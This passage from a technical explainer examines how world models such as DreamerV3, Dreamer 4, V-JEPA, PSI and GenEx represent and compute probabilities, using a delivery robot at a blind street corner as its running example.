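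Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use this number to decide which sensors a DreamerV3 agent should ignore. In their experiments, surprise rose with the intensity of the noise they added to the sensor data. Their program first gives the world model each sensor's reading with the others blanked out, and ranks the sensors by surprise. It then starts again from the full set and blanks out one sensor after another, beginning with the most surprising. The agent acts on the latent state that gave the lowest surprise. During training, the program blanks out sensors at random so that a missing sensor does not cause surprise by itself.

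The team tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, with tasks involving a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. They also used Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards. In CARLA, the agent's inputs included a camera, a laser scanner and maps seen from above, and up to five of them failed at once. The faults included random pixel noise, jumps in brightness or contrast, stale frames, and glare that turned the picture white. At least one sensor always worked. The agent generally kept more of its reward than either an ordinary DreamerV3 agent or one that had trained with blanked-out sensors but could not choose among them. Against random pixel noise in CARLA, it roughly matched an agent that had trained on that noise.

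An agent whose only sensor is a single camera must rely on its own predictions when it rejects an image. For such agents, Zollicoffer and colleagues mainly used reconstruction error instead of the divergence. The program rejects an image if the error is more than five standard deviations from its normal average and cleaning up the image does not help.

They also tried the divergence in that role and compared it with a classifier that had trained on 200,000 images with and without random noise. The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* gives these average scores for the four-lane road, with 75% of the images corrupted:

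| Fault | Rejection by trained classifier | Rejection by surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pixel noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked regions | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Brightness or contrast jumps | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier did better on the fault it had seen in training and on blocked regions. Surprise did much better on the rest, although scores varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 634 and 131 for glare).

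Cosmos, Nvidia's video diffusion model, has no explicit prior and posterior to compare, so the team had it generate the next frame from a single input frame and rejected the input if the two frames differed too much. On a video of a robot arm pouring liquid, this raised a video quality score from 0.726 to 0.809 under glare, and from 0.755 to 0.810 on average over five faults. The score measures qualities like sharpness and smooth motion, not whether the generated liquid went where real liquid would.

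### A faulty camera or a rare event

The divergence measures only how far the belief moved, so it can't be used to distinguish a broken camera from a real but unusual event. Suppose the prior probability of a car at the corner is 0.005, low enough for the robot to go, and headlights then raise it to 0.90. The divergence is about 4.4 nats, far more than in the example with the brightening light. A program that rejects images with a large divergence would discard this one and leave the probability of a car at 0.005.

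Comparing sensors helps when an event shows up on several of them. A car in plain view registers on both the camera and the laser scanner, and the scanner still works when glare blinds the camera. But the reflection of a hidden car appears only in the camera image. The scanner data would look like an ordinary empty street, so a program that selects the least surprising set of sensors would tend to drop the camera, the only sensor with evidence of the car.

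*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* deliberately treats faults and novel events alike because the agent can't reliably interpret either. In both cases the agent should respond cautiously, such as by pulling over, and it needs a stable latent state to do so. In a demonstration with a potentially novel event, the agent failed every time when it made no special response, 63% of the time when ordered to respond cautiously, and 8% of the time when it also used the rejection method. Confusing a car with a fault does little harm if high surprise makes the robot stop, and is dangerous only if the robot keeps driving using its own predictions.

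Later frames can separate some of the cases. After a few images, a model that has seen enough cars should predict an approaching one well, so surprise should fall, while random noise stays unpredictable. But some faults cause little surprise. A frozen image of an empty street looks much like a fresh one, and in the CARLA tests performance declined almost steadily as the lag grew. A fuller solution would add "the camera is faulty" as a hypothesis, with its own prior and likelihood, and use Bayes' rule to weigh it against the hypothesis of a car.

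### Dreamer on robots, and what version 4 changed

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained four physical robots with DreamerV2's design and no simulator. A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour. When the researchers began pushing it with a pole, it adapted within ten minutes. A robot arm learned from camera images and joint readings to move balls between two bins, and within eight hours it was picking up 2.5 objects a minute. Two standard learning methods without a world model learned only to grasp a ball and drop it back in the same bin.

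The fourth robot, a small wheeled one, is the most relevant to the problem of hidden states. It had to reach a goal using only camera images, which left its orientation ambiguous, and Wu and colleagues report that it learned to resolve this ambiguity. A recurrent memory suits the task because the way the robot moves after a command reveals which way it was facing. Its success shows that the latent state held useful information, but a robot can reach its goal even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

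Dreamer 4 dropped the recurrent state-space model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) argue in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that earlier versions lacked the capacity for complex real-world scenes. In the new design, one network compresses each frame into a code. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then generates the next frame's code from random noise in four denoising steps. It uses the actions and the preceding frames, which cover up to 9.6 seconds in the video game Minecraft.

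This model predicts much richer scenes. Human players using it as a simulated Minecraft completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. An agent that trained only on recorded play and inside the model found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 games of an hour each, which no agent had done before without practising in the real game. The team also trained the model on robot video, and people could then steer the imagined robot to flip a bowl or move a towel.

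However, probabilities are harder to get from Dreamer 4 than from DreamerV3. DreamerV3 computes the probability of every latent class in one pass, while Dreamer 4, like other diffusion models, needs repeated samples to estimate a probability. It generates 21 frames per second on one high-end processor, so drawing 299 one-second futures one after another would take nearly five minutes. Dreamer 4 also has no separate posterior, because each observed frame joins the context for the next prediction. Surprise would therefore need another measure, such as the frame error used with Cosmos. The context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so it no longer includes a car that went behind a wall before then.

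Two training choices affect the odds the model learns. Half of the agent's training data is recordings of the player succeeding at a task, but Hafner and colleagues train the predictions only on the other half, an even sample of all play. Otherwise the model would predict success too often. They also give the noisiest stage of denoising a tenth of the weight of the cleanest, which improved picture quality. Coarse structure forms at the noisy stage, perhaps including whether there is a car at all. A real network may therefore learn the odds less accurately, although one with unlimited capacity would learn the same odds under any such weighting.

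### Predicting features instead of pixels

Dreamer learns by reconstructing images, so part of its training goes into reproducing details such as wet leaves and ripples in puddles. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, avoids this by predicting *features*, the numbers that a trained network computes from a video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes training the model first on internet-scale video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings to learn the effects of actions. When given intermediate goals, the model could plan how a robot arm should grasp and move objects in places that were not in its training data.

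In training, the program hides parts of a video and a network predicts the features of the hidden parts. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, which sees the whole video, supplies the correct answers. *Human-JEPA* (2026) gives the loss as

$$\left\| \hat z_{\text{hidden}} - z_{\text{hidden}} \right\|_1$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual features. V-JEPA 2.1, a 2026 successor, adds a similar term for the visible parts, which makes the features more detailed at each position in the image.

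Huang (2026) argues in *VJEPA* for ignoring unpredictable detail. (The V stands for "variational", not "video" as in Meta's V-JEPA.) A model that has to reproduce its input must use capacity on random variation, even when it is irrelevant to the task, while a model that predicts features can leave it out. In a small simulated system with a strong random distractor, the feature predictors recovered the underlying signal, but the distractor misled the models that reconstructed their input.

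At the street corner, this advantage could become a weakness, because the unpredictable detail is the irregular flicker that distinguishes a faulty lamp from a car. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that the model's abilities depend on the information its features capture.

Another objection is that the model returns a single prediction. Suppose one feature would be 1 if a car comes (probability 0.625) and 0 if the lamp is flickering (probability 0.375). Squared error is lowest on average for a prediction of 0.625, which is the semi-transparent car again. The absolute error in the loss above is lowest on average for a prediction of 1, which leaves both the lamp and the odds out of the forecast. *Branch-JEPA* (2026) calls this the "point-valued support bottleneck".

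Huang replaces the single prediction with a distribution and shows that the usual squared-error version is equivalent to a Gaussian of fixed width. Another variant multiplies the learned prediction by a separate prior, which can encode a goal or a physical rule. In principle, an operator could use this prior to supply different odds for a quiet yard without retraining, but someone would first have to divide out the odds that the learned prediction already contains from its training data.

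A single Gaussian still has only one peak. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) uses a weighted mixture of several, so each outcome can have its own probability and spread. In one test, a point in a two-dimensional space jumped to one of two separate regions, with known odds that depended on where it started. Huang measured the gap between the predicted and true distributions by energy distance, which is zero for a perfect match. The distance was 0.869 for a single prediction, 0.191 for one Gaussian and 0.002 for a mixture of two. The Gaussian and mixture models were about equal in size. The test used simulated points, not camera images, so it shows that the method can recover known odds but not that it would do so on a street.

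Huang has the program choose a branch once for the whole multi-step forecast, because choosing again for every frame could make an object go left, then right, then left again. Branch-JEPA also keeps several outcomes, representing each as a single weighted point. It retained 10.3% more effective outcomes than the comparison model, and in all five paired runs it had a better Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

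A planner can still lose this information if it averages the outcomes before choosing an action. Suppose a pedestrian in front of a robot is equally likely to step left or right. The average position is in the middle, so a planner that uses only the average would treat both sides as clear, and the pedestrian would step to whichever side it picked half the time. Huang recommends averaging the costs of the outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves, as in the choice between going and waiting at the corner.

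## How Probabilistic Structure Integration gives a probability to every patch of an image

Probabilistic Structure Integration (PSI), a world model that Stanford's NeuroAI Lab introduced in September 2025, computes explicit probabilities for the image itself, whereas DreamerV3 computes them for a latent state whose values have no fixed meaning. PSI divides each video frame into small square patches. Given any set of known patches and the position of an unknown one, it returns a probability distribution over the unknown patch's possible contents.

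At the blind corner, the known patches could be the robot's current frame, and the unknown patch could show wet ground in the next frame. PSI could estimate, without drawing any samples, how likely that patch is to turn bright. But the robot needs the probability that a car is coming, and bright ground can have other causes.

### Turning an image into a sequence

*World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (Kotar, Lee et al., 2025) describes a model that works like a large language model, predicting the next item in a sequence of *tokens*, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. A smaller network, the quantizer, first converts an image into such a sequence by turning each patch of 16 × 16 pixels into four codes, each with 65,536 possible values. The first code gives a low-resolution version of the patch and the other three add detail. A frame of 512 × 512 pixels has 1,024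 patches and therefore 4,096 codes.

The quantizer encodes each patch without using its neighbours. Many other image quantizers spread information across the frame, so changing one code can affect the far side of the picture. Local codes let a user replace one patch without changing the rest of the input.

Words in a sentence come in a natural order, but patches in an image do not. Many image models simply go row by row from the top left. PSI instead puts a *pointer token*, which gives a position in the frame, before the codes of each patch, so the sequence can visit the patches in any order. Lee, Kotar and colleagues (2025) had introduced this design a few months earlier in *3D Scene Understanding Through Local Random Access Sequence Modeling*. With pointers *p* and contents *v*, the network computes

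$$P(v \mid p_0, v_0, p_1, v_1, \ldots, p_{k-1}, v_{k-1}, p)$$

where the last pointer, *p*, marks the unknown patch. The network predicts that patch's four codes one after another, so the probability of one exact patch is a product of four numbers.

During training, the program shuffles the patches of each example at random, and the network learns to predict each patch from the ones before it. Because the order varies, a single network learns to predict from many different subsets of patches. It is not trained to predict the pointers, because their order is random. PSI has 7 billion parameters. Kotar and colleagues trained it on about 1.4 trillion tokens from 3 million video clips, in sequences of two to four frames that span up to four seconds.

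PSI is trained with a cross-entropy loss, as the headlight detector is. This loss pushes PSI toward the correct probabilities for its training footage but does not guarantee that it learns them.

### From patches to a whole image

The *chain rule* of probability turns these predictions into the probability of a whole image. Take an image with only three unknown patches and some invented numbers. The ground is bright with probability 0.5. If the ground is bright, the wall beside it is bright with probability 0.4. If both are bright, the kerb is bright with probability 0.9. The probability that all three are bright is

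$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

The order of the patches should not change the joint probability. If the model goes from the kerb to the wall to the ground, the factors might be 0.3, 0.8 and 0.75, which also multiply to 0.18. But a real network might return 0.70 for the last factor, which would make the product 0.168. Guo and Ermon (2025) make the same point in *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding*, where language models that work in any order give different joint probabilities for different orders unless they have unlimited data and capacity.

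*Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022) reports that people compute the product for a few random orders, typically just one. The same paper warns against dividing two such estimates to get a conditional probability, because the result can be above 1. PSI can avoid that error by putting the known patches first and predicting the unknown ones from them, since its probabilities for the next code always add up to 1.

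### Why patches drawn in parallel can contradict each other

PSI can generate an image in two ways. *Sequential sampling* draws one patch, adds it to the known patches, and then draws the next. A whole 512 × 512 frame takes 1,024 such steps. *Parallel sampling* draws all the unknown patches in one step from the same known patches. It is much faster, but it draws each patch without taking into account what it drew for the others.

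Suppose two headlights are always both on or both off, and each is on half the time. Sequential sampling draws the left lamp first and then makes the right one match. Parallel sampling in effect flips two separate coins:

| Left lamp | Right lamp | True probability | Parallel sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | On | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| On | Off | 0 | 0.25 |
| Off | On | 0 | 0.25 |
| Off | Off | 0.5 | 0.25 |

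Half the parallel samples show mismatched headlights. Each lamp is still on in half the samples, so the probabilities for individual patches are correct and only the combinations are wrong. Parallel sampling can therefore be used to estimate how likely one patch is to be bright, but not how likely the whole frame is to show a car.

*Entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty, gives the size of this error. For a patch with possible contents *v*, it is

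$$H = -\sum_v P(v) \log_2 P(v)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. Each headlight has 1 bit, but the pair together also has only 1 bit, because the second lamp adds no uncertainty once the first is known. The difference is the *total correlation*:

$$C = H(\text{left}) + H(\text{right}) - H(\text{left and right}) = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

In *ParallelBench*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in language models that write several words at once. Such a model may produce "New City" because "New York" and "Mexico City" are both likely. Even for an ideal network, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one-step parallel samples is at least the total correlation between the words. Generating the words over more steps lowers this limit, which reaches zero when the model draws one word at a time.

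A model can compromise by drawing some patches together and others in sequence, but choosing the groups is difficult. For *Walk fast but be careful* (2026), Bansal, Cho and colleagues trained a network on random walks through graphs, where they could calculate the true odds. Ignoring the dependence between positions drawn together caused roughly ten times as much error as the network's individual predictions. They also proved that no simple rule for choosing what to draw together is always best. In one small graph with three branches, drawing the two least uncertain positions at each step always produced a valid path, while drawing two random positions did so 78% of the time. In another type of graph, random pairs were better by more than 66 percentage points once the graph was large enough.

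Kotar and colleagues suggest that a robot could sample patches in parallel where entropy is low and sequentially where it is high. Low entropy limits the error from sampling in parallel, because the total correlation can't exceed the sum of the patches' entropies. But the robot can't tell from entropy alone which of the uncertain patches depend on one another.

### Using entropy to decide where to look

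PSI computes the entropy of every unknown patch in one parallel pass, and Kotar and colleagues use the resulting map for what they call uncertainty management. In their example, PSI receives a frame of a moving camel and predicts a later one. The entropy is highest at first around the animal's limbs and edges. The program then gives PSI the real content of the patch with the highest entropy, recomputes the map and repeats. The first few revealed patches show that the camel has moved, and later ones show where it is. Parallel samples differ widely at the start and are almost identical by the end. Often, fewer than 10% of the patches determine nearly all of a frame.

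Revealing a patch gives the network a new observation. The network adds it to the known patches and recalculates the probabilities of the others, which corresponds to the update in Bayes' rule. If the left headlight turns out to be on, the probability that the right one is on should rise from 0.5 to 1. PSI has to learn this relationship from video, so the accuracy of its updates depends on its training.

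Kotar and colleagues propose using the map for active perception, in which a robot chooses where to point its sensors, but they do not test this on a robot. A robot that always looked at the patch with the highest entropy might waste time. Suppose a patch of leaves moving in the wind has 3 bits of entropy and a headlight patch has 1 bit. The robot would look at the leaves, even though they have no connection to anything else in the scene and seeing them would not change any other probability. Seeing the headlight would also settle the other headlight.

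A better rule would choose the observation most likely to change the robot's decision. To apply it, the robot would need to know how each possible observation would affect the probability of a car, and the entropy map doesn't contain that information. The robot also can't reveal any patch it chooses, as the program did with the camel. It can zoom in on the reflection, but it has to roll forward to see the side street.

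### Motion probabilities and multiple futures

The "structure" in PSI's name refers to quantities such as depth, object outlines and *optical flow*, the motion of each part of the image between two frames. Kotar and colleagues extracted these by comparing the model's predictions. To follow a point, for example, the program adds a faint dot to the first frame and finds the patch in the second frame whose predicted distribution changes most. They then added flow to the model as a new type of token, placed between the two frames, and continued training for another 0.5 trillion tokens.

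Flow tokens reduced a serious error in the odds. Without them, PSI often generated a still frame even when the scene clearly showed motion, such as a person in mid-stride. Kotar and colleagues call this "motion collapse" and explain that the model assigned most of its probability to the safe prediction that nothing moves. It had learned the wrong odds even though its loss function rewards correct ones. At the corner, motion collapse would produce too many futures in which nothing comes out of the side street. With flow tokens, the model first samples a motion and then draws a frame to match. On a measure of video quality where lower is better, its score for frames half a second ahead fell from 307 to 173 on YouTube clips, and from 223 to 198 on a smaller set of real videos.

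Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026) developed the flow version further in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR. They define the motion probability of a patch as the total probability of all flow codes that stand for more than a minimum amount of movement:

$$P_{\text{motion}}(p) = \sum_{f \,\in\, \text{moving}} P(f \mid \text{known patches}, p)$$

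If a patch has probability 0.70 of staying still, 0.20 of moving left and 0.10 of moving right, its motion probability is 0.30. The program can calculate this for every patch in one pass, because the network gives a probability for each flow code. The program also inserts a token for a stationary camera, so that camera movement does not count towards the motion probability.

The resulting maps give cups and toys a higher motion probability than walls and floors. Kotar and colleagues present them as a way for a robot to find objects it can move, and as a source of uncertainty estimates for safe manipulation. The colours in their published heatmaps show relative probabilities, and the absolute probabilities are far lower in still scenes than in moving ones. A cup on a table may therefore appear bright in a heatmap even if it has only a small chance of moving.

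Motion maps treat each patch separately, so Venkatesh and colleagues use sequential sampling to generate complete futures. The user can add a virtual "poke", a flow token that sets one patch in motion, and the model generates motion for everything else. After a poke to a bear's head, the samples showed several different but physically consistent movements of the rest of its body. An earlier model from the same line of research predicted only one motion for each poke, so it blended the case where a person's hand moves alone with the case where the whole body moves with it.

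To find an object's outline, the program pokes it eight times and keeps the pixels that consistently move in the direction of the poke. The main test was SpelkeBench, a set of 500 images that Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*. It marks things that move as a unit and leaves out sky, ground and fixtures such as kitchen sinks. The 2026 paper reports these results:

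| Task | Benchmark and score | PSI | Best competing method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outline the object at a given point | SpelkeBench, overlap with the correct outline | 0.681 | 0.623 (SAM2) |
| Find every movable object | SpelkeBench, F1 | 0.38 | 0.36 (ProMerge) |
| Outline a part that moves separately | DragAMove, overlap | 0.410 | 0.287 (Flow Poke Transformer) |
| Move an object in 3D | 3DEditBench, accuracy of the edit | 0.776 | 0.679 (Perception-as-Control) |

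F1 combines the share of predicted objects that are correct with the share of real objects found. The difference in F1 was not statistically significant. SAM2, which learned from human-drawn outlines, scored only 0.17 on that task because it split scenes into many pieces that don't move separately.

Venkatesh and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost with parallel sampling. In an outlining test with eight pokes, the overlap score was 0.641 with parallel sampling, 0.672 with 64 sequential steps and 0.677 with 256. Most of the benefit came from the first 64 steps, so for this task a robot could stop there and save a lot of computation with little loss of accuracy. The task may be unusually insensitive to sampling errors, though, since averaging over eight pokes can hide mismatches in any one of them.

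These benchmarks test whether PSI can identify which parts of a scene belong together and draw them in a new position, but not whether patches with a motion probability of 0.30 move 30% of the time.

### Adding the robot's actions

PsiBorg, a 2026 version for robots, adds actions as another type of token. NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* describes training it on internet video, recordings of many kinds of robot, and paired images and actions from a two-armed robot. The same network can predict what the camera will see after an action, choose an action that leads to a goal image, or estimate how long the goal will take to reach. Predicting that time first, and then the action, worked much better than predicting the action from the goal image alone. In videos, the lab demonstrates PsiBorg on new objects and scenes, but it gives no benchmark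 scores.

With actions among its tokens, a model of this type could predict what the delivery robot would see if it rolled forward. But an action in a recording can also be evidence about the scene. Suppose that human operators recorded the training data, and that they could hear approaching cars although the model gets only the camera images. A car is coming in 20% of the recordings. The operators go in 90% of the cases without a car and in 2% of the cases with one. Among the recordings in which they go, a car is coming in only

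$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.02}{0.20 \times 0.02 + 0.80 \times 0.90} \approx 0.0055$$

A model that had learned these odds perfectly would give a car a probability of about 0.55% whenever its input included the action "go". That is below the robot's 1% threshold, so the robot would go. But deciding to go doesn't keep cars away, so the real probability of a car is still 20%.

This is why statisticians distinguish between observing an action and making it happen. Kotar and colleagues acknowledge that PSI does not sharply distinguish the two. They treat an artificial input, such as a poke, as if the model had observed it, and rely on the network to generalize correctly. That seems to work well for pokes, but it would be risky for decisions that people in the training data based on something the camera missed.

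### From pixels to causes

PSI's explicit probabilities, like a diffusion model's likelihoods, apply to exact image content, not to a cause such as an approaching car. Suppose, unrealistically, that only 204 next frames are possible. Four show an empty street and have a probability of 0.05 each. The other 200 show a car, in different positions and colours, and have a probability of 0.004 each. The most probable images show an empty street, but the total probability of a car is 200 × 0.004 = 0.80. A robot that compared only the most probable image of each kind would wrongly conclude that an empty street is much more likely than a car.

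Nobody can write out that sum for real frames. Even if PSI gave each of the 4,096 codes in a frame a probability of 0.9, the exact frame would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁸⁷. The robot therefore has to count samples again, using a readout such as a car detector. A good chance of seeing a 1% event requires 299 samples, which would take about 306,000 patch draws if the program sampled each frame fully in sequence, although a computer can process many samples at once.

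The sampling settings also affect which pictures the model produces. Kotar and colleagues mention the usual options from language models, including top-*p* sampling, which keeps only the most probable codes, just enough of them to reach a set share of the total probability. This can make pictures cleaner, but it may also mean that a rare car never appears in the samples.

The motion map avoids sampling because it adds up probabilities within a single patch. The robot could do the same for "this patch of ground gets brighter", but even a perfect forecast of that patch would not determine the probability that a car is behind the wall. In the earlier street-corner example, the robot gave the car a probability of 0.625 and a brighter frame 0.6875. A robot that gave the car 0.46875, the faulty lamp 0 and neither 0.53125 would also give a brighter frame 0.6875.

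Later frames can distinguish between these beliefs, because a car eventually comes into view and a lamp doesn't. To identify the cause from generated video, the program has to continue each sample at least until a car would have appeared. PSI's training sequences cover four seconds at most, and those in the 2026 paper cover one second. Kotar and colleagues list longer predictions, and the memory they would require, among the open problems.

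Neither they nor Venkatesh and colleagues report a calibration test. A fairly simple one for motion would be to collect the patches to which PSI gives a motion probability near 0.30 and check whether about 30% of them moved in the next real frame. The team selected internet videos for action and discarded those with too little movement, so PSI may overestimate motion on a quiet street, unless some remaining motion collapse biases it the other way.

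Testing the probability of a car would take more work, because someone would have to build the readout and then compare its counts with recordings in which the side street later came into view. The benchmarks CaliBench and PAWBench make similar comparisons for other video models, using outcomes with known odds. An error could come from PSI's odds, the sampling settings or the car detector, so the test would also need to check the detector separately on real frames.

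## How Generative World Explorer imagines the view from another place

Getting the probability of a hidden car from a video model requires interpreting the model's output. In Generative World Explorer (GenEx), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University introduced in November 2024, a multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images) does this. The video model generates what a camera would see from somewhere else in the scene, and the multimodal model uses those images to choose an action.

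*GenEx* (Lu, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver at a green light when the taxi in front suddenly stops. The driver imagines the view from the taxi, realizes that an ambulance may be coming, and clears the way. The paper calls this "imagination-driven belief revision", because the agent changes its belief without moving or receiving a new camera image. Whether this change is legitimate depends on what a generated image can add to the real one.

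### One decision, step by step

The agent starts with a panorama, a flat picture that covers every direction, as a world map covers the globe. It also has an instruction, such as going to the blue car's position and facing the same way. GPT-4o, the multimodal model in the main experiments, processes the panorama and returns one move, such as a 30-degree turn to the right or one metre forward.

A turn only shifts the panorama's pixels sideways, so it needs no video model. For a forward move, the video model generates the frames that a camera would record on the way. The last frame becomes the new panorama, and the loop repeats until GPT-4o returns "stop", all without the agent moving.

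The program then cuts the panorama into six ordinary pictures, like the faces of a cube. It gives them to GPT-4o with a written description of the scene, a question and four possible actions. GPT-4o is instructed to reason and then give each action a percentage, with the percentages adding up to 100. The agent therefore gives a probability for each action but no explicit probability for the ambulance.

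The scene does not change over time during the imagined walk. At the delivery robot's corner, GenEx could show a car in the side street, but not whether the car is moving or whether a lamp is flickering.

### The panoramic video model

Lu and colleagues started from Stable Video Diffusion, an existing video generator, and retrained it on panoramas. The left and right edges of a panorama show the same direction, but an ordinary training loss does nothing to make them match, and early versions had a visible seam. The team therefore added a term that rotates the generated and the real video by the same random angle before comparing them:

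$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \left\| E(T(\hat x)) - E(T(x)) \right\|^2 + (1-\lambda) \left\| \hat\epsilon - \epsilon \right\|^2$$

Here *x* is the real video, *x̂* the generated one, *T* the rotation and *E* a network that compresses video into a latent code. The second term is the usual diffusion loss, the error in predicting the added noise *ε*, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The rotation often moves the seam into the middle of the picture, where a mismatch counts like any other error. The extra term improved the score from 81.9 to 69.5 on a measure of video quality where lower is better. Six separate networks, one for each face of the cube, scored 196.7.

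The training clips come from virtual worlds in four styles: a realistic city, an animated world, a city with little surface texture, and a world of plain cubes and cylinders. In each clip the camera travels 20 metres straight ahead without hitting anything. The team trained a separate model on each style. What a model learns about what tends to be behind a corner therefore comes partly from how designers built these worlds.

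Each frame takes about 1.9 seconds to generate and covers 0.4 metres, so a video of ten metres of imagined travel takes about 46 seconds. Generating 299 such videos one after another, enough for a good chance of seeing an event that has a 1% probability, would take nearly four hours.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the imagined world stays consistent by moving the camera around 1,000 random closed loops. They compared the last generated picture with the real one at the start, using the mean squared difference between the codes that an image-recognition network computes for each. The error stayed below 0.1 even on loops of 20 metres. On real Google Street View panoramas, which were not in the training data, the model trained on the realistic city had an error of 0.105, compared with 0.269 for the six separate networks.

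This measure rewards a model for remembering the starting point but doesn't check anything it invented along the way, so a model that always imagined an empty side street could get a perfect score. The model trained only on cubes and cylinders still scored 0.147 on real streets, which suggests that a model needs little knowledge of what streets contain to achieve a fairly low error.

### Imagining what someone else can see

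In the multi-agent version, the agent makes one imagined journey to each of the other road users. GPT-4o uses each generated view to infer what that road user knows, then chooses an action based on all of these inferred beliefs. In one test question, the agent has stopped at a red light where right turns are allowed. Another car is approaching quickly to make that turn, and a pedestrian is crossing in front of the agent. Whether the agent should warn the pedestrian depends on whether the pedestrian can see the car.

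The agent's own panorama may settle that question, because it shows the car, the pedestrian and whatever stands between them. At the blind corner, however, a pedestrian on the far pavement can see into the side street and the robot can't, so a view generated from the pedestrian's position would contain an invented side street. The pedestrian's behaviour is still evidence, because someone who steps back from the kerb has probably seen something.

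### Scores with and without imagination

The test set, GenEx-EQA, has more than 200 virtual traffic scenes. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Lu and colleagues report these percentages of correct decisions:

| Decision-maker | Input | One agent | Several agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Text only | 27.7 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | Text and real view | 46.1 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | With GenEx | 85.2 | 94.9 |
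| People | Text only | 44.8 | 21.2 |
| People | Text and real view | 91.5 | 55.2 |
| People | With GenEx | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The average probability that GPT-4o gave to the correct action also rose, from 44% to 78% with one agent and from 21% to 69% with several. These averages don't measure its calibration, because that would require the probabilities it gave to the actions it chose, right or wrong.

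People who saw only the real view answered 91.5% of the single-agent questions correctly. Most of these questions could therefore be answered without GenEx, though GPT-4o had failed to do so.

The control scenes support the same conclusion. If a scene has an ambulance driving towards the agent, the set also includes one with the ambulance driving away. If the agent's input were identical in both scenes but the right action differed, any method would average at most one correct answer out of two. A score of 94.9% is possible only if no more than about a tenth of the multi-agent questions are in such pairs. Most of the inputs must therefore contain some clue to the answer, either in the picture or in the text, which in one question mentions what sounds like an alarm.

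The human gains are harder to interpret because every participant answered first from the text, then with the real view, and finally with the GenEx video. Part of the improvement may come from thinking about the same question for a third time. For GPT-4o, Lu and colleagues don't report a control in which the model plans the same imagined journey without seeing the generated pictures. This would have been useful because deciding where to look may help by itself.

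### Whether an imagined view is evidence

After a real observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that observation is under the hypothesis. For imagined observations, Lu and colleagues give this formula instead:

$$\hat b(s) = \prod_i p_\theta(\hat o_{i+1} \mid \hat o_i, \hat a_i) \; b(s)$$

Here *b* is the belief over states *s*, *ô* an imagined view, *â* an imagined move and *p*<sub>θ</sub> the video model. None of the factors from the video model depends on *s*, so they multiply the probabilities of the car and the lamp by the same number. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the belief is unchanged. In the experiments, GPT-4o revises the belief from the pictures, without using the formula.

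An ideal reasoner would not change its belief after imagining the side street. The generated view depends on the robot's image, the model's training and random noise. A car actually on that street can influence the view only through the robot's image, which the robot already has. Averaging over correctly weighted imagined views also returns the belief the robot started with, as in the earlier calculation with the next camera frame. A companion paper, also called *GenEx* (2024), describes the imagined views as forming "priors (expectations)", which is more accurate than "observations".

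Real decision-makers are not ideal, and one way imagination can help them is by supplying information that the decision model lacks. Suppose GPT-4o would give a car at the corner a probability of 0.30, while a video model trained on many wet streets draws a car in 62.5% of its samples. Moving to 0.625 is an improvement if the video model's odds are better. But those odds come from old footage, and if that footage is unrepresentative, the move makes the estimate worse.

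The generated view may also help the decision model use information that was already in its input. For example, whether a parked van blocks a pedestrian's view follows from the geometry of the panorama, but GPT-4o may judge this correctly only after the video model has drawn the scene from the pedestrian's side. In standard information theory, processing an image cannot add information about the world to it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead defines information relative to what a limited observer can extract, and under that definition computation can create it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what such observers can learn from data.

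The taxi example works this way too. Using invented numbers, suppose an ambulance is nearby in 2% of such situations, and a taxi stops at a green light 80% of the time when one is nearby and 1% of the time otherwise. If the taxi stops, Bayes' rule gives a 62% probability that an ambulance is nearby. The only evidence is that the taxi stopped. Imagination brings the ambulance to mind as a possibility and may help estimate the 80%.

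### How one picture can create false confidence

A decision model that mistakes a generated view for a real one can do serious harm. At the corner, before the ground brightened, the right probability of a car was 0.10, so a perfectly calibrated video model would show an empty side street nine times in ten. Suppose the decision model treats this picture as a real observation that is right 95% of the time. An empty street then lowers its probability of a car from 0.10 to about 0.006, which is below the robot's 1% threshold, so the robot goes even though the real probability is still 0.10. With the earlier penalties of 100 for a collision and 1 for waiting, its average loss is about 9.1, compared with 1 if it always waited.

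More imagined pictures make this worse if the decision model treats each one as a new observation. They help if the program counts how many show a car, which would be about one in ten. But Lu and colleagues do not report generating several videos of the same move, so their results don't show how often a different video would have changed the decision.

*Believing is Seeing* (Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome, 2024) had already combined repeated samples. It used image generators to extend a photograph of a room beyond its edges many times, ran an object detector on each result and merged the detections into a map of where an unseen object, such as a chair, might be. Because the map's values always add up to 1, it shows where a chair is likely to be if there is one, but it can't express the possibility that there is none. *3D-Belief* (2026) samples several explicit 3D hypotheses about the unseen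 parts of a scene.

### MindJourney and the value of more views

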